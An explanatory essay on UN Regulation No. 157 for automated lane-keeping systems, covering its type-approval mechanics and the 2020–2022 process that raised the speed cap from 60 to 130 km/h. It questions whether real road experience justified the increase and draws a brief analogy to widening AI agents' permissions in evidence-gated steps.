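# Raising the speed limit for automated lane keeping from 60 to 130 km/h, and what it shows about widening AI permissions in steps

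## The lane-keeping regulation and its 2022 amendment

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS), which steer, brake and accelerate a car on motorways. The driver need not watch the road but must be able to take over. The regulation dates from 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021. Wessling (2022), in *UN allows autonomous vehicles to drive up to 130 km/h*, called it the first binding international regulation on vehicles with this level of automation. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Japan, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

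The first version of the regulation capped ALKS speed at 60 km/h, roughly the pace of dense motorway traffic. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h and let the car change lanes by itself.

### What an ALKS does

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, using a standard from SAE International, an engineering association. The standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), calls Level 2 "partial" and Level 3 "conditional" driving automation. An ALKS belongs to Level 3. These names don't show the difference that matters, which is who is driving. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the general public, explains that with a Level 2 feature on, "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals and your hands idle, and you must supervise constantly. With a Level 3 feature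 on, "you are not driving", even though you sit in the driver's seat.

A Level 2 car may hold its lane just as well as a Level 3 car on the same road, so the two levels can look identical from outside. The level depends on the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver and is being negligent. The level also applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, which may offer a Level 2 feature on one road and a Level 3 feature on another.

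Driver assistance has its own UN regulation, which appears in EU law as Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). In January 2026 UN delegates endorsed extending those rules to a broader set of assisted manoeuvres. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, criticises the decision in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) as opening the door to risky technology. Regulation No. 157 also keeps automation and assistance separate inside the car. When an ALKS switches off, the car may not switch by itself to an assistance mode that continues steering or holding speed. The driver takes over the whole task, apart from some steering support that may fade out gradually.

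In the 60 km/h version of the text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), the system is off whenever the driver starts the engine, and the driver has to turn it on deliberately. It becomes active only if the driver is belted in the driver's seat and available to take over, the system's self-check has found no fault that affects its operation, the recorder that logs exchanges of control between human and machine is working, and the weather and road are suitable. If any of these conditions later lapses, the system must generally begin to hand back control.

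While active, the system performs the entire driving task. It keeps the car between the lane markings, chooses the speed, brakes for a stationary vehicle and keeps its distance from the car in front. The minimum distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that grows with speed. At 60 km/h (16.67 metres per second) the gap is 1.6 seconds, which gives about 27 metres. More generally, the system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. For dangerous situations that the regulation does not spell out, the benchmark is how far a "competent and careful human driver" could have reduced the risk.

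The driver may look away but has to stay awake and in the seat. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls, have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. It must also do so if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The regulation covers only the vehicle, so whether the driver may read a newspaper while the system is driving depends on each country's traffic law.

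The system's request that the driver take over is called a transition demand. If an event is known in advance, such as the motorway exit at the end of the route, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the driver doesn't react. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The dashboard shows hands on a steering wheel, with a sound or vibration, and any entertainment on the car's own screens shuts off. Within four seconds the warning becomes more insistent. The system keeps driving throughout. The driver can end the demand by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting a gaze at the road ahead or the mirrors.

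If nobody responds, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the system stops the car by itself. The manoeuvre may begin no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, or immediately if there is a severe failure. Under the original text, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop inside its own lane, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 60 km/h takes about four seconds and 35 metres. The system then stays off until the driver restarts the engine. This leaves a stationary car in a live motorway lane, which is a tolerable hazard in a traffic jam but a much worse one where other cars arrive at full speed.

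### Type approval and the 1958 Agreement

Before selling cars of a given design, a manufacturer needs type approval, an authority's certificate that the design meets the regulation. The legal basis is a 1958 treaty, whose current text is set out in United Nations (2016). The manufacturer submits documents and a representative vehicle to the approval authority of one country. The authority, or a testing organisation it designates (a "technical service"), carries out the inspections and tests. If the design passes, the authority grants the approval, and the manufacturer certifies that every car it then builds is identical to the approved one. The treaty also recognises self-certification, the method used in the United States, in which manufacturers vouch for their own products and the state may check samples afterwards.

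The 1958 Agreement rests on mutual recognition. A country that applies a UN regulation must accept approvals that any other such country has granted under it, "without requiring any further testing". An approval from the German authority is therefore valid in Japan. This saves manufacturers a great deal of duplicated work, but it also means that other countries rely on one authority's judgement of a manufacturer's evidence, so how carefully that authority examines the evidence matters to them too. A party to the Agreement can still decline to apply a particular regulation.

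The regulations come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known by its old committee number, WP.29. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum in Geneva, but its membership extends far beyond Europe. According to the forum's official guide, UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), WP.29 meets three times a year, and any UN member state may take part. Vehicle manufacturers also participate. Non-governmental organisations have a consultative role in which they supply technical data, sometimes draft proposals, and in special cases pay for tests and pass the results to the experts writing the rules.

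Six specialised working parties draft the texts. GRVA handles automated vehicles; WP.29 formed it in 2018 from its former group on brakes and running gear. Once GRVA agrees a text, it goes to WP.29, where a committee made up only of governments votes on it. A change to an existing regulation needs the support of four-fifths of the parties present and voting. The parties applying the regulation then have six months to object, and the change fails if more than one-fifth of them do.

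### The limits of 2020 and the change of 2022

Type approval allows a system to act only within an approved envelope, a set of conditions on speed, road type, manoeuvres and the state of the driver. In 2020 the envelope for an ALKS was narrow. The car could travel at 60 km/h at most and could not cross a lane marking, even to avoid a crash. The driver could use the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways and similar roads. The driver also had to be belted and available throughout.

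The conditions in which a manufacturer designs its system to work, called the operational design domain, must fall within those the regulation allows but can be much narrower. For speed, the regulation sets the legal cap, the manufacturer declares a maximum for its own system at or below that cap, and the system selects a lower limit when rain or poor visibility shortens the range of its sensors.

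The introduction to the regulation describes the 60 km/h limit as applying "in a first step", not as the speed at which automated driving stops being safe. It also describes the whole regulation as the first regulatory step for automated driving in traffic. At least one of the early limits had more to do with the drafting schedule than with risk. The original text covered only passenger cars, and the group accepted this restriction to finish on time, according to a later proposal to include goods vehicles in *UN R157* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the forum's documents. WP.29 extended the scope to goods vehicles through a supplement, the forum's term for a smaller change to a regulation, which entered into force on 22 June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

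The increase to 130 km/h needed a larger revision, which the UN system calls a series of amendments. GRVA sent its draft to WP.29 for a vote in June 2022, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, and WP.29 adopted this "01 series" at its 20 to 24 June session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). It entered into force on 4 January 2023. The amended text, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), sets the cap at 130 km/h but allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. Such a system can aim for the hard shoulder or another safer place to stop, whereas the original text had every car stop in its lane. It may also change lanes in ordinary driving, such as to overtake, if the manufacturer has built and demonstrated that ability. The rules on permitted roads, the seat belt and checks on the driver's availability stayed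 the same. So did the ten-second wait before a minimum risk manoeuvre, although a car covers about 360 metres in that time at 130 km/h, compared with some 170 metres at 60 km/h.

### Evidence gates

Germany presented a proposal for 130 km/h at GRVA's September 2020 session, as GlobalAutoRegs records. This was four months before the regulation entered into force, so no authority could yet have approved a car under it. The timing is a reason to look more closely at Wessling's report, which describes the 2022 amendment as building on the experience that countries had gained since adopting the regulation. On that account, regulators granted a narrow permission, saw how it went and then widened it, an approach that appeals to anyone who has to decide how much a machine may do unsupervised.

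An evidence gate requires specified evidence before anyone widens a permission, and it can apply to the rule or to each product. A gate on the rule would bar WP.29 from voting for 130 km/h until it had, say, crash records from a set number of kilometres driven under the 60 km/h limit. With a gate on the product, the rule already permits 130 km/h in principle, but each manufacturer must show that its own system meets the requirements for that speed before selling any car that uses the system.

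Type approval is a product gate. It can establish that a car meets the requirements, but not that the requirements are right for 130 km/h, because that judgement was made when the rule was amended, before any manufacturer applied for approval under it. The 1958 Agreement's amendment procedure sets majorities and waiting periods but does not require any specific evidence before the vote. Countries may insist on evidence before they vote in favour, and whether they did so here depends on what happened in Geneva between 2020 and 2022.

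The same issue arises wherever regulators or companies extend what an automated system may do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29 adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA responded that regulatory frameworks "should evolve as evidence accumulates". Similarly, a company might let an AI agent read a customer's files, later let it send messages, and then let it spend money. It could require evidence about the particular agent at each step, or evidence that agents with such powers are acceptable at all. Regulation No. 157 is a rare case in which a binding international rule widened a machine's permissions and left a public record of how. Whether its method would work for AI systems depends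 first on which of these two kinds of evidence it actually required.

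## Where permission is granted, extended and withdrawn

A driver can use an ALKS above 60 km/h only if decisions at three levels allow it. WP.29 sets the maximum that the regulation allows, an approval authority decides what a particular vehicle type may do, and each country decides whether to apply the regulation and what its own traffic law permits. The 2022 amendment changed only the first of these, so existing systems were still limited to 60 km/h when it entered into force on 4 January 2023.

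### The rule, the vehicle type and the country

The regulation caps the system's speed at 130 km/h, and within that cap each car is limited to the speed its manufacturer declared when applying for approval. The approval form in the 2023 United Nations text has entries for this speed, the sensors, the software and the kinds of lane change the system can perform. The approval covers a vehicle type, meaning vehicles that do not differ in the design of the ALKS or in features that significantly influence how well it works. Cars sold under one model name may therefore belong to different types, for instance if some have a sensor that others lack.

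The 1958 Agreement has 60 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record, and 57 of them apply Regulation No. 157. A party that does not apply the regulation can notify the UN that it will, and the regulation enters into force for that party on the sixtieth day after the notification. The European Union applies it "on a compulsory basis".

Mutual recognition allows an approved type onto a country's market, but an ALKS must still obey the traffic rules of whichever country it is driving in. In a table on the approval form, the manufacturer declares the countries where the system has been assessed against local traffic rules, along with any restrictions. A car whose approval is valid in dozens of countries may therefore have a system assessed for only one of them. Above 60 km/h, even the minimum distance to the car in front comes from national rules, so the same car may have to keep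 a different distance after crossing a border.

In practice the lowest of these limits applies. If a manufacturer has approval for a car to use the system at up to 95 km/h and the motorway limit is 80, the system may drive at up to 80. Raising the regulation's ceiling from 130 to 150 would not allow that car to go any faster.

### Three meanings of speed

The regulation also defines three speeds for the system itself, which are easy to confuse in news reports about "130 km/h cars".

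The declared speed, called the specified maximum speed, applies "under optimum conditions" and depends on how far ahead the sensors can reliably recognise a target. A speed of 60 km/h requires a declared sensor range of at least 46 metres, and 130 km/h requires at least 150 metres.

The maximum operational speed is the limit the system selects under current conditions. Suppose a car has a specified maximum speed of 95 km/h and heavy rain cuts its detection range to 60 metres. In the regulation's table, 60 metres corresponds to 80 km/h, so a system that followed the table would lower its limit to about 80. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle when travelling at whatever limit it selects.

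The present speed is how fast the system is driving in the current traffic. In a queue moving at 30 km/h, the present speed is 30 km/h, although the maximum operational speed may still be 80 km/h.

Only the specified maximum speed goes on the approval form, and the 2022 amendment raised the highest value allowed for it. The maximum operational speed can fall and rise many times during one journey without anybody notifying an authority.

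### Revision, extension and new approval

A manufacturer that modifies an approved vehicle type must notify the authority that approved it. The authority can decide, in consultation with the manufacturer, that the modified type needs a new approval. Otherwise it amends the existing one. The regulation gives no threshold for choosing between the two.

The lightest kind of amendment, a revision, applies when details in the manufacturer's technical description have changed and the authority thinks the change "unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects". The authority then reissues the affected pages. The clause also requires that "the foot controls still meet the requirements", which seems to be left over from a regulation about pedals.

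A change counts as an extension if it requires further inspections or tests or alters anything on the approval form itself, or if the manufacturer requests approval to a later series of amendments. The authority gives each extension a serial number and informs the other countries that apply the regulation.

A higher declared speed doesn't count as a revision, because the speed is an entry on the form. If the existing approval is to the original 60 km/h text, the manufacturer also has to move to the 01 series. The manufacturer submits each such change to the authority as it arises. Section 10 of the regulation has no procedure for agreeing a plan of future changes, though some regulators in other fields agree such plans.

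### Knowing which software is in the car

These procedures date from a time when cars changed little after leaving the factory. A software update can now change an ALKS after the car is sold, so the authority needs a way to tell which software its approval covers. The regulation uses an identifier called the R157 Software Identification Number (R157SWIN).

The manufacturer defines the software identification number, which stands for all the software relevant to approval under Regulation No. 157. An update to the music player need not change it. If new software alters how the ALKS works in ways the regulation covers, the number must change too. The number goes on the approval form, with instructions for reading it from the car. Manufacturers that don't store the number in the car must declare the software versions instead.

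The R157SWIN also lets a crash investigator check whether the car was running software approved for 60 km/h or for a higher speed, because the recorder that logs exchanges of control must make clear which software was present at each event.

A separate regulation, *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), governs software updates in general, and a manufacturer needs a valid approval under it to get an ALKS approved. It also provides for a certificate covering the manufacturer's system for managing updates. For each update, the manufacturer must record which approved systems the software may affect, whether it affects their compliance, and whether the manufacturer sought approval for it.

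The manufacturer therefore judges first whether an update needs to go to the approval authority. ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), written for India's own standard on software updates, lets the company carry out an update without contacting the authority if it doesn't affect compliance, as with many bug fixes. The company must still document the changes and use a safe and secure process. If the update will or may affect compliance, the company has to seek an extension or a new certification. The duty in Regulation No. 157 to notify "every modification" applies to modifications to the vehicle type, and a bug fix that leaves the ALKS performing as before arguably doesn't modify the type.

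A lot then depends on the authority that checks the company's update process, which may not be the one that approved the car. In March 2026 Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority had certified the update process and another had issued the type approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Germany proposed that the same authority should do both. The United Kingdom objected at first that this would have large consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities. By May both countries had submitted a proposal on the matter with France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

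A manufacturer must also declare any automated driving function whose hardware and software are in the car at the time of production, even if the function is disabled. For example, it may build a car with the sensors and software for 95 km/h, switch that function off and plan to activate it later. The function must be declared, and it must meet the regulation's safety assessment requirements before anyone uses it. This stops a company from installing an ability unannounced and treating its activation as a minor change. Because the rule applies only when both hardware and software are present, it seems not to cover a car built with long-range sensors whose software is unfinished. That software would have to go through the update procedure when it is added.

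### Why older approvals survive

An amended regulation needs rules for approvals that authorities granted under the old text. Section 15 of Regulation No. 157 sets two dates, 1 September 2023 and 1 September 2027, that determine when countries must accept each other's approvals.

| Approval | Must other countries that apply the regulation accept it? |
|---|---|
| To the original text, first issued before 1 September 2023 | Yes, until 1 September 2027 |
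| To the original text, first issued after 1 September 2023 | No |
| To the 01 series | Yes, since 4 January 2023 |

Neither date cancels an approval. After 1 September 2027 a country may refuse to recognise approvals under the original text, but it does not have to. Authorities can still grant new approvals under the original text and must continue to extend existing ones. A manufacturer could therefore replace a sensor in its 60 km/h system and have the old approval extended without moving to the 01 series.

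In the United Nations text of the 1958 Agreement, the duty to recognize approvals concerns placing vehicles on the market, and section 15 doesn't require the owner of a registered car to stop using its ALKS. An approval can remain in force after the manufacturer stops building the car, because production doesn't count as finally discontinued if the manufacturer intends to obtain further approvals for updates to cars already on the road.

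Leaving the old approvals in place does little harm when the new text mainly permits more. The older cars don't have to meet some newer requirements, such as those on responding to emergency vehicles, but they also remain limited to 60 km/h. Keeping the old approvals would matter far more if the new text were more restrictive.

### A car goes from 60 to 95 km/h

Suppose a manufacturer sold a car in 2022 that was approved under the original text with a declared speed of 60 km/h. The manufacturer has now written software that can drive at 95 km/h, the speed to which Mercedes-Benz raised its own system. The following has to happen before an owner may use the new software.

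1. The manufacturer checks the hardware. The regulation's table requires a forward detection range of 75 metres for 90 km/h and 90 metres for 100 km/h, so 95 km/h needs 82.5 metres. The car must also be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, which requires sensors that cover the traffic beside and behind it to at least 9 metres on each side of its centre. If the car lacks such sensors, new software won't help.
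2. The manufacturer assesses the update under Regulation No. 156 and records the result. There is little room for argument in this case, because the declared speed changes and tests at 60 km/h say nothing about 95.
3. It applies to the authority that granted the original approval and asks for approval to the 01 series. The authority decides whether to extend the old approval or require a new one.
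4. The authority and its technical service examine the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on a track and on public roads. Among other things, they verify that the sensors detect a road user at the declared distance or further.
5. If the car passes, the authority issues a form with the new speed, the lane-change ability and the new R157SWIN, and informs the other countries.
6. The manufacturer declares in which countries the system has passed an assessment against local traffic rules. National law may also require something for the registration of the changed cars, a step that ICAT places after the extension and before the update. These procedures are national ones. A UN group circulated a summary of them in December 2023, a month after Germany's vehicle authority had presented its own, as the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* records.
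7. The manufacturer tells the owner what the update is for, which functions it changes and how long it will take. If installing it on the move could be unsafe, the car must be impossible to drive in the meantime. Afterwards the owner must be able to find out whether the installation succeeded and what has changed in the manual.
8. The owner starts the car and turns the system on, on a suitable road, in a country whose traffic law allows its use. The system will drive at 95 km/h only if conditions, traffic and the local speed limit permit.

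Zastrow (2021) illustrated much the same sequence in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, using the UN regulation on steering as the example. An update that affects compliance leads to an extension of the approval and a new software number before it reaches the car.

The administration of approvals is not fully settled. Every approved car carries an indelible mark, and the first two digits of the approval number on it show the series of amendments. A software update can't change the mark on a car built under the original text. A UN action plan from November 2025, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, calls for a numbering system for extensions that takes account of software updates. According to the plan, a car has to comply at particular moments during its life, as well as when it goes on the market. Under its mandate, also on GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible may sort updates into categories. In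 September 2026 GRVA was still discussing common wording on software numbers and updates for thirteen regulations, including No. 157, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026).

### Withdrawing an approval

Widening a permission in steps is easier to accept if regulators can reverse a step that goes wrong. Section 12 of Regulation No. 157 gives them little power to do so. It lets an authority withdraw an approval if the manufacturer fails the conformity of production requirements, meaning that cars leaving the factory don't match the approved type or don't meet the regulation. The authority may inspect at any time but normally does so once every two years.

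Under the 1958 Agreement, if a country applying a regulation finds that approved vehicles do not conform to their type or to the regulation's requirements, it tells the authority that issued the approval. That authority must ensure that the manufacturer corrects the fault. If the fault concerns a technical requirement, the issuing country must immediately inform all other countries applying the regulation. After considering the effect on safety, those countries may prohibit the sale and use of the vehicles on their territory until the manufacturer has corrected the fault. If the fault persists for three months, the issuing country must withdraw the approval, temporarily or permanently, but it may allow up to three more months unless another country applying the regulation objects.

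All this depends on a finding of non-conformity. The Agreement has no separate procedure for a type that passed every test but turned out to be dangerous. This gap is smaller for an ALKS, because Regulation No. 157 requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk, which it defines as more overall risk than a competently and carefully driven manual car. If cars of an approved type kept hitting debris that a careful driver would have avoided, a country could argue that they had never met the regulation.

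But it would have to prove this. Manufacturers must report critical incidents to approval authorities, and a country can ask for the information on which another authority based its approval. Even so, a country with a few hundred such cars may see too few crashes to show that the overall risk has risen.

The case is harder when the regulation itself is at fault. Suppose ten seconds turned out to be too short for many drivers to take over safely at 130 km/h. A car that waited exactly ten seconds before starting its minimum risk manoeuvre would still comply with the text. To find the car non-compliant, the issuing authority would have to accept that a car can obey the specific rule and still break the general one, which the manufacturer would surely dispute. Amending the regulation is the more natural remedy.

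### Lowering the limit for cars already sold

WP.29 could lower the speed cap by the same procedure it used to raise it. It has tightened other parts of the regulation, for example by restricting automated lane changes in 2025. A new series of amendments could also set a date after which countries need not accept approvals to the version that allows 130 km/h. But the amendments wouldn't by themselves slow down cars already on the road. Under the Agreement, authorities may also keep issuing approvals to earlier versions, although other countries can refuse to recognise them once the transitional period ends.

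Under Regulation No. 157, it must be impossible to activate a system that "can no longer meet the requirements of this Regulation". This clause probably concerns a car whose sensors have failed or worn out. Read literally, it would also let a lower speed cap disable every faster ALKS, but that reading fits badly with the transitional provisions that keep old approvals valid.

Leaving the regulation would be slower still. A country must give one year's notice and keep accepting other countries' approvals during that year. The approvals it has granted remain valid unless it withdraws them. If it leaves the 1958 Agreement altogether, its departure takes effect after twelve months, and the approvals it has granted last another twelve.

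National traffic law seems to be a quicker route. An ALKS must follow the traffic rules of the country it is in, so a new speed limit applies to both old and new cars. A country could perhaps set a lower limit for automated driving alone. Manufacturers or other governments might object that such a rule uses traffic law to restrict what the country must accept under mutual recognition. The Agreement provides for disputes to be negotiated and then, unless a country has opted out of arbitration, arbitrated.

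The remaining route is a recall, in which the manufacturer sends out software with a lower speed limit. Regulation No. 157 already requires manufacturers to have a process for dealing with safety gaps found after registration and for updating the cars. In Finland, the transport agency Traficom has issued instructions that allow over-the-air recalls, subject to Regulation No. 156, until national or international rules replace those instructions. Lowering the speed could take much less technical work than raising it, because the car needs no better sensors to drive more slowly. The declared speed on the form would change, so the authority would still have to issue an extension, but it would have less reason to demand new tests.

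Narrowing a permission against a manufacturer's wishes is much harder. The company has to show that its system is safe enough to go from 60 to 95 km/h, but a government that wants to bring it back to 60 has to show that the system is not safe enough, or persuade other governments to change the rule. Changing the rule takes a four-fifths majority, a requirement that once protected the 60 km/h limit and now protects the 130 km/h limit. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 39 parties took part in votes on this regulation in November 2023 and again in November 2024. With that turnout, eight votes would be enough to defeat a lower limit. The European Union's representative may cast the votes of the member states that apply the regulation. The United Nations lists 24 of them, so the EU could block a change in either direction by itself.

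Owners' willingness to cooperate also depends on what the update does. The sequence in Zastrow's slides begins with an owner who wants to update the car, which is a reasonable assumption when the update raises the maximum automated speed by 35 km/h, but much less so when it removes that increase.

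## How the speed limit came to be raised

On 15 July 2020, according to the United Nations document list, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h. This was three weeks after WP.29 had adopted the 60 km/h regulation and six months before that regulation entered into force, so work on the increase began before any manufacturer could use the original rules. A second German proposal with the same date would have let the car change lanes.

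In a 2022 statement reproduced in Werner's *UN Regulation extends automated driving up to 130 km/h*, UNECE nevertheless said that the amendment "builds on the experience in various countries" since the original regulation was adopted. The session reports of GRVA, the working party that drafted the amendment, and the dates on its papers can be used to check what that experience could have been.

### Germany's proposal and its opponents

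GRVA discussed the two proposals in September 2020. According to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, delegates from Austria, China, Denmark, the European Commission, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, the Republic of Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom were "rather supportive" and offered technical comments. Four other countries were not supportive, but their stated reasons had little to do with whether a car could drive itself safely at 130 km/h.

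Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was reviewing its traffic rules on the basis of the 60 km/h limit. Its delegate called an increase at that point counterproductive. Japan, Canada and the United States supported neither proposal. They referred to the Framework Document on Automated/Autonomous Vehicles, in which WP.29 sets GRVA's priorities on automation. Their objection, as summarised in the report, was about the order of work. Two other groups were already preparing general requirements for automated vehicles (FRAV) and methods for validating them (VMAD), and an amendment to one regulation could settle questions that those groups were supposed to answer for automated driving as a whole.

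An organisation called SAFE came closest to demanding evidence. Its delegate asked for a clear roadmap and mentioned the challenges that Level 3 technology posed for approval authorities and technical services. A few completed approvals would have helped to show whether authorities could assess such systems properly, but there were none in September 2020.

GRVA didn't resolve the disagreement. It noted that WP.29 set its priorities and that several countries wanted to work on the amendments, and it decided to consult the committee that coordinates WP.29's work. The United Nations list of documents for 2021 shows that a special interest group on Regulation No. 157 was meeting by 15 January 2021, a week before the regulation entered into force.

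Canada and the United States, which were among the four opponents, and China, which was in favour, do not apply the regulation, according to the United Nations treaty record. They could argue in GRVA but had no vote on the amendment. The other two opponents, Japan and Switzerland, could vote. Japan had come to support the work by February 2021. The reports of later sessions mention no further Swiss objection.

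### The special interest group

The United Kingdom co-chaired the special interest group and reported on its progress to GRVA. In February 2021 its delegate said the group hoped to meet every month and finish by September. Besides speed and lane changes, the group was dealing with goods vehicles and with how an ALKS should respond to emergency vehicles.

At the same session the American delegate argued that the group was doing two jobs. The first was to extend the regulation to more kinds of vehicle, raise the speed and allow lane changes in emergencies. The second was to allow what he called convenience lane changes, which he thought belonged to FRAV. The distinction is sensible, because an emergency lane change gets a car out of danger, whereas pulling out to overtake a lorry adds a risk in order to save time. However, WP.29 eventually adopted a text that drops the distinction and allows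 both kinds of lane change.

Japan and France both thought the timetable ambitious. Japan wanted it adjusted if necessary, to leave enough time for technical discussion and for coordination with FRAV and VMAD. France considered the pace necessary but said the group had not discussed some important details, including speeds, accelerations, decelerations and tyres. Owners replace a car's tyres several times, sometimes with winter tyres, and grip varies between sets, so a car that stops in time on the tyres used for its approval may not do so on a later set. France wanted the rules to address this as a safety risk.

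The group held eleven meetings in 2021. Its papers deal with questions that engineers can work on without a fleet of cars: how far ahead the sensors must detect an obstacle (Sweden and France), what distance to keep from the car in front (Japan and a Korean testing institute), how hard the car can realistically brake (the associations of carmakers and suppliers), and how to judge whether the system performs well enough (the European Commission's research centre). Japan alone submitted more than twenty papers, although it had not supported the proposal a few months earlier.

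The subject was still unfinished when the target date arrived. At GRVA's session of September and October 2021, the British delegate listed the matters on which the group had made progress for higher speeds, as GlobalAutoRegs records:

- keeping a following distance in line with national traffic rules
- driving smoothly enough to avoid "string instability", in which each car in a line brakes a little harder than the one ahead until traffic further back comes to a halt
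- limiting the harm from collisions with wrong-way drivers and with pedestrians on the motorway
- matching speed to the range of the sensors, and slowing down if the sensors or brakes are impaired
- a new model of the performance to expect from the system

Other points remained open, and GRVA took no decision. At the French delegate's request, the British delegate also presented the group's draft for 130 km/h.

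Formal proposals followed in December 2021, one for lane changes and one for speed. At its session of 24 to 28 January 2022, GRVA had them combined into a single text and asked WP.29 to vote on it in June, subject to a last review in May. The group's leaders had circulated a compromise on lane changes only a week before the session. Combining the proposals meant that a government that wanted the higher speed but shared the American view of convenience lane changes would have to accept or reject both, a consequence the reports don't discuss.

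The May review dealt with substantive parts of the text. Since January, the special interest group had been working on the lane-change ability a system needs to drive faster than 60 km/h, when a car may cross a lane marking deliberately or to avoid a crash, what the recorder must store, the tests and the transitional rules. The delegates went through several versions during the week and made further changes on the last day, after which GRVA adopted the text. The lane-change requirement for exceeding 60 km/h was therefore among the last things the drafters settled, about a month before the vote.

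### The vote in June 2022

By then few people seem to have expected the amendment to fail. The Express Tribune's *Self-driving cars may speed up to 130 km an hour* (2022) reports that UNECE announced "a new milestone in mobility" on 10 June, before WP.29 had voted.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022), dated 31 May, recommended that the EU vote in favour. It covered changes to 32 UN regulations, including those on motorcycle helmets, retreaded tyres and child seats, and justified all of them with the same phrase, "to reflect experience and technical developments". It argued from the single market, trade and the competitiveness of the European car industry, and described external expertise as "not relevant for this proposal". A document covering so many regulations would not be expected to include a safety analysis of one of them, so little should be read into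 its absence. But the repeated phrase shows that "experience" is a stock word in this setting, and it may be one when UNECE uses it too.

WP.29 adopted the amendment later that month. GlobalAutoRegs lists no vote count for it, although it does for later changes to the regulation, all of which passed unanimously. The closest earlier comparison is the vote on extending the regulation to goods vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 40 of the 56 parties then applying the regulation were present, of which 37 voted in favour, three abstained and none voted against.

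The amendment would have been hard to stop. With 40 votes cast, it would have taken nine votes against to defeat it under the four-fifths rule, and only two of the original opponents had a vote.

The six-month objection period gave opponents a second chance to block the amendment, but at least 12 of the 56 parties would have had to object. Fewer than 12 did, if any, and the amendment entered into force in January 2023. The vote had come 23 months after Germany's proposal, and the rule became binding almost 30 months after it.

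### What experience existed by then

The table sets the work on the amendment beside the history of the cars that were supposed to provide the experience.

| Date | Work on the 130 km/h limit | Cars under the 60 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Germany submits its proposals | The regulation is not yet in force |
| January 2021 | The special interest group meets | The regulation enters into force |
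| September 2021 | The group's target date for finishing | No approval yet |
| December 2021 | The formal proposals are ready | Germany approves the first system |
| January 2022 | GRVA asks for a vote in June | Germany briefs GRVA on the assessment |
| First half of 2022 | GRVA and then WP.29 adopt the text | Mercedes-Benz plans to launch in Germany |
| August 2022 | The period for objections is running | Mercedes-Benz is still the only manufacturer offering such cars |

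Mercedes-Benz received the first approval, for a system called Drive Pilot. Butcher (2021) reported it in *Mercedes meets legal requirements for L3 driving on German roads* on 9 December, two days after the date on the formal proposal for 130 km/h. The launch in Germany was planned for the first half of 2022, first in the S-Class and then in the electric EQS (Autovista24, *Mercedes-Benz gains type approval for L3 autonomous system*, 2021). Two months after the vote, Geiger (2022), in *Learning to Run at Level 3*, still described Mercedes-Benz as the only manufacturer offering such a car.

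So any road experience with approved cars before the vote could only have come from one manufacturer's launch in Germany, and it covered at most about six months. The approval was only weeks old when GRVA asked for the vote in January, and all driving under it was at 60 km/h or less.

The group might still have learned something from a few months of data, had anyone submitted it. The United Nations lists 169 documents for 2021 and another 49 for 2022. None of their titles mentions crashes, distances driven, failed takeovers or other results from an ALKS in customers' hands. Countries could also have learned something from vehicles operating under purely national permissions, but no title mentions results from those either. Most of the papers are draft text, comments on draft text, test specifications or proposals for assessing performance. A paper on braking or following distance may well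 include measurements that its title doesn't mention. Still, a government with safety results from the first Level 3 cars would have had good reason to present them under a title that made them easy to notice.

One paper did come out of practical experience with the regulation. In January 2022 Germany briefed GRVA on the first approval, and GlobalAutoRegs records that the German delegate described how much time and work the full assessment had taken and answered questions from China and the Netherlands. This was useful to countries whose authorities might soon have to assess faster systems, and it partly answered the concern SAFE had raised in 2020. But the briefing covered the assessment before approval and contained nothing about how the cars behaved afterwards. It also came 18 months after Germany had made its proposal, so it can't have been a reason for the proposal.

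On the most charitable reading, "experience" in UNECE's statement meant experience of putting the regulation into effect. Germany had completed an assessment, Britain's transport department had presented its considerations on implementing ALKS in February 2021, and Switzerland had been adapting its traffic rules. Several countries therefore had experience of this kind, and the drafters could use it. But the statement can't support the impression it easily gives, which Wessling's report passed on, that countries had tried automated driving at 60 km/h and found that it worked well enough to go faster.

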